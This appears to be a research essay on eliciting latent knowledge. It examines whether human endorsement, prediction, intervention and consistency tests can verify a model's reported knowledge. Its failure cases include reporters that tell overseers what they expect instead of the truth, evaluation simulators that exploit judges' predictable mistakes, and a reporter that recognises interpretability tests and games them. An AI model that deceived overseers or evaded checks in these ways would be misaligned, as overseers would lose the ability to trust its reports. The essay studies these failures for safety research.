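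The most closely related human studies evaluate short labels for single neurons or features. According to the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), researchers most often show people the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and ask whether the label is a correct and plausible summary. A few ask whether the label matches the feature's effect on the model's output, which is closer to a test of faithfulness. The survey also reports that human evaluation is less common in this field than in related research on language.

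Ratings based only on the strongest examples can be misleading. A feature might respond most strongly to football reports but also to weather forecasts and recipes, and people who saw only the football reports would approve the label "sport". *Beyond Top Activations* criticises existing ratings by online workers for this reason, and also finds them noisy.

*Semantic Regexes* (2025) tested how well people understood features from their descriptions, comparing ordinary phrases with a more structured notation. It included only features for which both descriptions were accurate, so it can show which format is clearer but not how often people would accept a false description.

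The evidence on natural language autoencoders is little more than an anecdote. Zhang and Turner printed two descriptions of the same passage about exercise, one from their ordinary autoencoder and one from the autoencoder that had started with falsehoods. Both were vaguely on topic and quoted the right last word, but almost all their details were invented. If forced to choose, Zhang and Claude would each have picked the ordinary autoencoder's description as more likely to be right.

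## What the evidence implies for endorsement as a test of translation

Without a direct experiment on the endorsement test, the case against it relies on evidence from similar tasks. It has four premises and a conclusion:

- When people cannot check a claim, their endorsement is only weak evidence that it is correct.
- People cannot check a translation of knowledge that they do not have.
- A search for translations that people endorse favours the most convincing wrong ones.
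- No known form of training reliably makes people better judges of such claims.
- Therefore, people's endorsement is not sufficient to show that a translation is correct.

Even if this argument succeeds, endorsement may still be useful evidence. The argument only rules out treating it as the final check.

### How much an endorsement adds

The highest likelihood ratio in Palod and colleagues' exam study was about 1.4. One endorsement at that ratio would raise a translation's chance of being correct from 10 to about 13.5 per cent, or from 50 to 58 per cent for a yes-or-no question.

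More judges would help a great deal if they erred independently. Suppose that each judge endorses 70 per cent of correct translations and 50 per cent of incorrect ones. Ten independent endorsements would multiply the odds that a translation is correct by 1.4¹⁰, or about 29, and raise the probability from 10 to 76 per cent. Ten endorsements provide much less evidence if the judges share mistakes. For example, all ten might react to the same feature in some translations, such as a reassuring phrase, and so give the same verdict on them, while judging the rest independently.

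| Translations on which the judges share a verdict | Chance that a translation is correct if all ten endorse it |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| 1 in 100 | 39% |
| 1 in 10 | 17% |
| 1 in 2 | 14% |

Ten independent judges would all endorse an incorrect translation only about once in a thousand, so even rare shared mistakes can outnumber these coincidences. If the judges share a verdict on one translation in ten, shared mistakes account for 98 per cent of the incorrect translations that all ten endorse. A vote of eight to two is then better evidence than a unanimous one, because a split means that the judges did not all react to the same feature. After such a vote, the translation has a 37 per cent chance of being correct.

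Real verdicts won't divide neatly into shared and independent ones, but people who read reasoning text in Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg's study often agreed on the same wrong answers, and pooling their answers helped only a little. Choosing judges with different training, or giving them different information, would probably improve a panel more than making it larger.

### People with years to study

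Most of the people in these experiments had no special training and only minutes to make each judgement. Christiano and colleagues instead imagine people who might spend several years studying a model. They don't expect anyone to have that much time for a real system, but they want to be confident that a team with enough time could succeed.

This is a good objection to using the figure of 1.4, since experts with years to study might do far better. But the ratio would have to be 171 for one endorsement to raise a translation's chance of being correct from 10 to 95 per cent. Even experts who endorsed every correct translation could endorse at most one in 171 incorrect ones. We don't know how close long study would bring people to that standard, because the study of grandmasters did not ask them to reject false accounts of AlphaZero's concepts.

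Another objection is that accepting a wrong answer is not the same as endorsing a false translation. Errors in a translation might be easier to notice, because a full translation makes many connected claims and an exam answer makes only one, or harder, because people have at least studied the subject of an exam answer. The bail experiment is closer to the endorsement test because its law students judged an account of a model. Most of those who saw the misleading accounts trusted the model, but they had no chance to investigate it. The evidence therefore supports the first premise for people who judge quickly from a written account, but much less for people who can run their own tests.

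Christiano and colleagues also hope that the right correspondence would "click into place", and psychologists have studied how far people can trust this feeling. On problems with one right answer, such as anagrams, solutions that come with a feeling of insight are more likely to be correct than others. Ideas without a single right answer may be different. In *The Aha! Glow*, McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a study in which 53 professional writers and 45 physicists reported their most creative idea each day for two weeks and rated the ideas again six months later. On a seven-point scale, the writers' ratings of ideas that had come with an "Aha!" fell from 5.07 to 4.59, while the physicists' rose from 3.98 to 4.45. McGuinness and colleagues suggest that this is because physicists tend to work on problems with a definite solution. A translation of a model's knowledge also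 has a right answer, at least for clear questions, so these results are mildly encouraging.

But people can have a feeling of insight for reasons unrelated to the claim they are judging. In *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022) asked 3,000 people to rate claims such as "people's core qualities are fixed". People rated the claims as truer when they also solved an anagram and had an "aha" moment. In a second experiment, with 1,564 people, this happened only when the claim and the insight came at the same time. The experiments in *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming* reliably produced false insights, mostly when an anagram looked like a word that the researchers had led people to expect. False insights felt weaker than true ones, so the strength of the feeling still gave some indication of whether an insight was correct.

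According to one theory, an insight feels right when it fits what a person already knows, so the feeling misleads people whose existing knowledge is wrong. If so, the feeling may be least reliable where the endorsement test most depends on it, because a human simulator's account of a scene fits people's existing knowledge as well as any account could. When that account is false, it might feel right at least as easily as the true one.

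### Clear questions that people cannot check

Christiano and colleagues limit their problem to questions that people already understand, and whose answers would be unambiguous to anyone who knew what had happened. For example, someone might secretly replace a chair with an identical one. If they replaced it piece by piece, we could argue about whether it was still the same chair. But an AI would be plainly wrong to say that the chair looked the same because nothing had happened to it.

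The AI does not have to teach people its own concepts. For example, it does not have to explain viruses to people who believe that miasma (bad air) causes flu. If ten guests fell ill after a party in the way these people attribute to miasma, Christiano and colleagues would want the AI to say that miasma was present, but not if someone had poisoned the guests. They regard this as a borderline case because the idea of miasma is too vague to give clear answers.

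Limiting the questions in this way avoids disputes about what alien concepts mean in human terms, but it does not give people a way to check the answers. The SmartVault's owner, for example, knows what it would mean for a thief to have taken the diamond but cannot tell from the footage whether that has happened.

Christiano and colleagues describe ways of making people harder to fool, but each has a limit. One is to have the person operating the vault label the scenes. Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds no sign of them, so only the operator can label the scene correctly. But a reporter could match the operator's labels by checking for all hundred vulnerabilities, using only human concepts. It would still miss an attack that corrupted the camera's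 memory through some property of transistors that people do not understand.

AI assistants could teach the operator about transistors. But a network may learn such things from data far more easily than people can through any process they can follow. For example, training a model to predict how proteins fold may be much easier than training one to explain why a particular protein folds as it does.

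In the most ambitious method, people would adopt the concepts that predict best. The method would search for the changes to a person's picture of the world that most improved their predictions, penalizing changes the person found improbable. Ideally, people would learn how transistors behave while still understanding "diamond" and "robber" as before.

With ontology mismatch, those familiar concepts may vanish. Christiano and colleagues mention in a footnote that the concepts might instead remain but change meaning without anyone noticing, which may be worse. "Diamond", for instance, might come to mean anything that looks like a diamond on camera, since that is all that matters for predicting footage. A judge with this concept could sincerely endorse the statement that the diamond is safe after a thief has replaced it with glass. The training would also seem to have worked, because the judge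 would make excellent predictions.

Christiano and colleagues look for possible cases, including unlikely ones. If a model's concepts include recognisable counterparts of everyday objects, people may be able to check a translation quite well. How far the second premise holds therefore depends on how much the model's concepts differ from ours, which may vary between models and topics.

### Choosing the translation that people like best

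The calculations so far assume that nobody chose the translation for its appeal. A search violates this assumption because it keeps whichever of many translations people endorse most.

Suppose again that one translation in ten is correct, and that people endorse 70 per cent of correct translations and 50 per cent of incorrect ones on average. Suppose also that one in fifty incorrect translations is unusually persuasive, so that 95 per cent of people endorse it, while about 49 per cent endorse each of the others. With enough judges to measure each approval rate exactly, the search picks an unusually persuasive incorrect translation if there is one, and otherwise picks a correct translation if there is one.

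| Translations compared | Chance that the best-endorsed one is correct | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 11 |
| 100 | 16% | 1.7 |
| 200 | 2.6% | 0.24 |

The likelihood ratio here is how many times more likely the search is to choose a given correct translation than a given incorrect one. A small search works much better than a single endorsement, because it usually includes a correct translation and no persuasive false one. But a large search almost always includes a persuasive false translation, so being chosen becomes evidence against a translation. Someone who measured the ratio on randomly chosen translations would find 1.4 and would not see this reversal.

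The result depends on the assumption that some false translations are more convincing than the true ones. If people endorsed 97 per cent of correct translations, a search through 100 translations would almost always choose a correct one. Supporters of the endorsement test can reasonably hope that, after long study, experts would find the truth more convincing than anything else. Their opponents expect that a large enough search would find a falsehood that convinces the experts even more. The experiments on training for approval show that a search can make errors more convincing, but they do not show whether experts who had studied the model would find any error more convincing than a correct translation.

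Training a reporter on people's verdicts is a very large search of this kind. Researchers could reduce the danger by developing a translation without those verdicts and asking people to judge it only at the end. But if they tried again after every rejection, they would gradually be searching for approval too.

Training can also reproduce mistakes that people make consistently. Christiano and colleagues point out that if an honest reporter needs 10,000 examples to learn its task, people's error rate must be well below 1 in 10,000. They think people could be accurate enough if they labelled only scenes they were sure about and an AI pointed out ways they might be wrong. Another remedy would be to penalise an answer only when people judge it clearly worse than an alternative. This would work even if people were often unsure, but not if they were confidently wrong.

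### What the impossibility theorem proves

Friedl and colleagues prove that even perfect feedback during training may not be enough. They represent the world as a network of causally connected variables, including an agent that answers questions about these variables and an evaluator that judges the answers. Training rewards answers that match the evaluator's best guess.

In one of their examples, an agent learns to say whether computer code is correct. An engineer labels the training examples and makes no mistakes, but would miss a subtle fault in some other code. Two different goals then fit the training equally well:

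*U* = 1 if *D* = *y*\*, otherwise 0

*Ũ* = 1 if *D* = *E*, otherwise 0

Here *D* is the agent's answer, *y*\* is the most probable answer given what the agent can observe, and *E* is the evaluator's judgement. The engineer is always right during training, so *y*\* and *E* always match, and an agent pursuing either goal earns full reward. When the agent meets code that would fool the engineer, *U* is higher if the agent says the code is faulty, and *Ũ* is higher if it says the code is correct.

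The theorem assumes that the evaluator is right throughout training but wrong in some other situation. It also assumes that the training strategy is "indifferent" between agents that perform perfectly in training, meaning that, as far as the developers know, it might produce any of them. If both conditions hold, training may produce an evaluation simulator, which reports what the evaluator believes, instead of an honest agent.

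Friedl and colleagues call an evaluator's mistake learnable if the agent's best guess about what the evaluator will say differs from its best guess about the truth. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that earns the maximum reward is an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes need not have this effect, because the agent cannot predict them. People's misreadings of reasoning text look more like learnable mistakes, since so many readers made the same ones.

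The theorem applies to any judge who would be wrong in some situation outside training, including one who has spent years studying the model. The problem arises even though the proof assumes there is no ontology mismatch, meaning that the agent and the developers have the same variables and every question refers unambiguously to one of them. Friedl and colleagues point out that without this assumption, it may be hard even to define honesty, because a question might refer to something that does not exist in the agent's model of the world.

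The theorem proves less than the phrase "impossibility of eliciting latent knowledge" suggests. It shows that training may produce an evaluation simulator, but not how likely this is. The result also depends mostly on the assumption of indifference, which is that training might produce any agent that performs perfectly. Since an evaluation simulator performs perfectly, it follows directly that training might produce one. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, such as simpler ones, and researchers can deliberately add such preferences.

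Christiano and colleagues consider several preferences that might favour the direct translator, such as penalising reporters that do a lot of computation. For each one, they find a possible case in which it fails, but they think that some deserve more research. The theorem also leaves open whether feedback based on the model's internal states, and not only on its answers, could help. Friedl and colleagues suggest this for future work. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to rely on people's verdicts alone, but it doesn't show that the problem has no solution.

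### Whether better judges would solve the problem

The premise about training is the least secure of the four, because it rests mainly on a lack of evidence. To test it, researchers could give one group long training in a model's concepts, leave a similar group untrained, and ask both to judge true translations and convincing false ones. If training greatly raised the likelihood ratio, the premise would be wrong. For now, anyone who relies on endorsement alone has to assume that such training would work.

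Even a good result would cover only the kinds of error that the experiment included. After the 2021 report, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* discusses several that would train a reporter on the verdicts of a sequence of judges, each more careful or better informed than the last, until the verdicts are always correct. Researchers could train on the first *N* judges and hope that the reporter would extend the pattern to the judges who are always correct.

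But the reporter might instead learn to imitate *H*(*M*), a judge somewhat better than any in the training data. It would then do well in training but still be wrong about any tampering that *H*(*M*) would miss. Labelling each verdict with the judge's level might prevent this, but the reporter could then learn how people produced the verdicts at each level. It would have no reliable basis for answering when someone asked for a level that people had never reached.

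Improving the judges is still worthwhile. Better judges would catch more tampering, so a thief or an AI would have to find a more obscure trick to deceive them. This could be enough in practice if the AI never found one. The argument that better judges are not enough matters most for AI systems that might find such a trick.

### If ideal endorsement defines correctness

All these objections concern endorsement as evidence of whether a translation matches the model. A supporter could instead define a correct translation as one that people would endorse with unlimited time, full information and no manipulation. Real people's mistakes could not refute this definition, just as a miscount does not refute the rule that the candidate with the most votes wins.

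The definition suits some questions better than others. If an AI builds something like a strawberry, atom by atom, whether it is a strawberry may depend only on what well-informed people would decide to call it. But whether a thief took the diamond does not depend on what anyone would say. If ideal judges could be wrong about the theft, the definition would count a false translation as correct. They could be infallible only because the ideal conditions ensure that they discover the truth, and in that case we might as well define correctness as truth.

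Christiano and colleagues give endorsement something close to a defining role in deciding what a powerful AI should aim for, but not in deciding whether a translation is correct. In their proposal, you would ask an AI about possible futures and choose the person you would most like to hand your decisions to. Usually this would be yourself a day later, in a future where you were safe and well fed. That person would choose a successor in the same way, and so on. The last person in the chain would judge how good the AI's plans were, perhaps using ideas that nobody has today.

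This proposal cannot also justify the reporter, because each person in the chain relies on a reporter for honest answers about what would happen. Small errors can also add up along the chain. If each of 100 handovers had a 1 per cent chance of going wrong unnoticed, the chance of all of them going right would be only 37 per cent.

Manipulation is a harder problem. Christiano and colleagues imagine someone who watches a ten-second advertisement, carefully chosen by a system designed to maximise the number of paperclips. Five years later, they decide to devote their life to making paperclips, and no step in their reasoning looks wrong. One possible safeguard is to compare many versions of the person who saw different advertisements. If almost all of them would reject a life spent making paperclips, the version who chose it probably should not decide. But this could give the wrong result if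 most versions had lived in conditions that impaired their judgement.

Anyone who adopts the definition therefore needs a procedure that real people can carry out, and a reason to think its results match the verdicts of ideal judges. We would have to know the procedure's likelihood ratio, measured against those verdicts, and a low ratio would be as serious a problem as before.

### What other tests would miss

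If endorsement is not enough, researchers could also test whether a translation predicts what will happen, whether changing the model has the effects the translation implies, and whether the reporter's answers are consistent. Each test catches some errors that people would miss, but a false translation could still pass any of them.

| Test | An error it can catch | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
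| Endorsement | A translation that makes no sense to people | A false account that people find convincing |
| Prediction | An account that conflicts with later events | A false account that leads to the same predictions |
| Intervention | An account that names something the model does not use | A translation flexible enough to produce the expected effects in any network |
| Consistency | Answers that conflict across similar cases | False answers selected for their consistency |
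| Agreement between reporters | A quirk of one reporter | A mistake that training produces in all of them |

Testing explanations by how well they help people make predictions can favour the human simulator, even though this seems the most objective test. Suppose a thief steals the diamond and makes the camera keep showing it. People may expect to see an empty pedestal if an honest reporter mentions only that the diamond is gone, but they will correctly expect to see the diamond if a human simulator reports that it is safe. For this reason, the Alignment Research Center rejects proposals to reward reporters for helping people predict the footage. A human simulator answers as if the world works the way people expect, so its answers suit the way people make predictions.

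Predicting how a model will behave has a similar weakness, since Lakkaraju and Bastani's misleading explanations matched nearly all of the bail model's outputs.

Intervention would have shown that those explanations were unfaithful. To test an explanation of a network's internal states, researchers usually choose an algorithm that the network might be using and find which parts of the network's activations correspond to the algorithm's variables. They then replace the part for one variable with the value it would have had for a different input. If the output changes as the algorithm predicts, this counts as evidence that the network uses the algorithm.

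Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this evidence can be worthless if researchers allow any mapping they like. Under fairly weak conditions, such as different inputs producing different activations, any network can be mapped perfectly onto any algorithm that gives the same answers. They confirmed this on a task in which a language model must complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Flexible mappings correctly predicted the effect of every replacement even in untrained models with random weights, and they also worked for small trained models that could not do the task.

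The usual remedy is to allow only linear mappings, in which each variable corresponds to particular directions in the activations. This makes it harder for random networks to pass, but the test can then miss information stored in a more complicated form, and there is growing evidence that networks store some information this way. Sutter and colleagues found that the mapping needed for a perfect match became simpler as a model trained. A successful intervention is therefore better evidence when the mapping is simple, and when an equally simple one fails on an untrained network. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a mapping to allow.

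A translation into English is also a mapping from activations, often a very flexible one, so the same warning applies. A reporter could even pass a test by recognising it. The Alignment Research Center describes a reporter that checks a particular part of the model's computation for signs of alteration. If it finds none, it answers as a human simulator. Otherwise, it works out which change the researchers wanted to make and gives the answers that a person would expect. Although this seems contrived, training could produce such a reporter if researchers rewarded reporters for passing these tests.

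Consistency tests compare a reporter's answers in different situations. Suppose a thief puts a screen in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt, half a second on the second, a quarter on the third, and so on. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames of the video, so nobody can see it happen. A direct translator gives almost the same answers for the ninth and tenth attempts, because almost the same thing happened, but a human simulator switches from reporting a theft to reporting that the diamond is safe.

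Researchers could penalise abrupt changes in a reporter's answers between similar situations, but they would first need to know which situations are similar. Two situations may produce similar activations in the model and still be very different, just as adding "not" to a sentence changes only one word but reverses its meaning. In that case, even an honest reporter would have to change its answer abruptly.

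Christiano and colleagues also suspect that a reporter could always find a false set of answers that passed the consistency tests people knew how to apply. If no such set existed, the tests alone would determine the truth. They hope that keeping up a false story across many unpredictable comparisons would take more computation than answering honestly, so training would favour honesty. They consider this plausible but have not shown it.

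Requiring several reporters to agree has the same limitation as using a panel of human judges. If training favours human simulators, most of the reporters may be simulators and agree for that reason, which would make an honest reporter look like the faulty one.

Most of these failures are hypothetical cases that researchers constructed to show that a method could fail, so they do not show how often it would. Combining the tests should help, because a false translation that fools people may still fail an intervention test, and one that passes an intervention test by using a very flexible mapping may look absurd to people. But researchers who train a reporter by rewarding it for passing all the tests would again be selecting for translations that pass every test, including false ones. They could keep some tests out of training and use them only to check the finished reporter.
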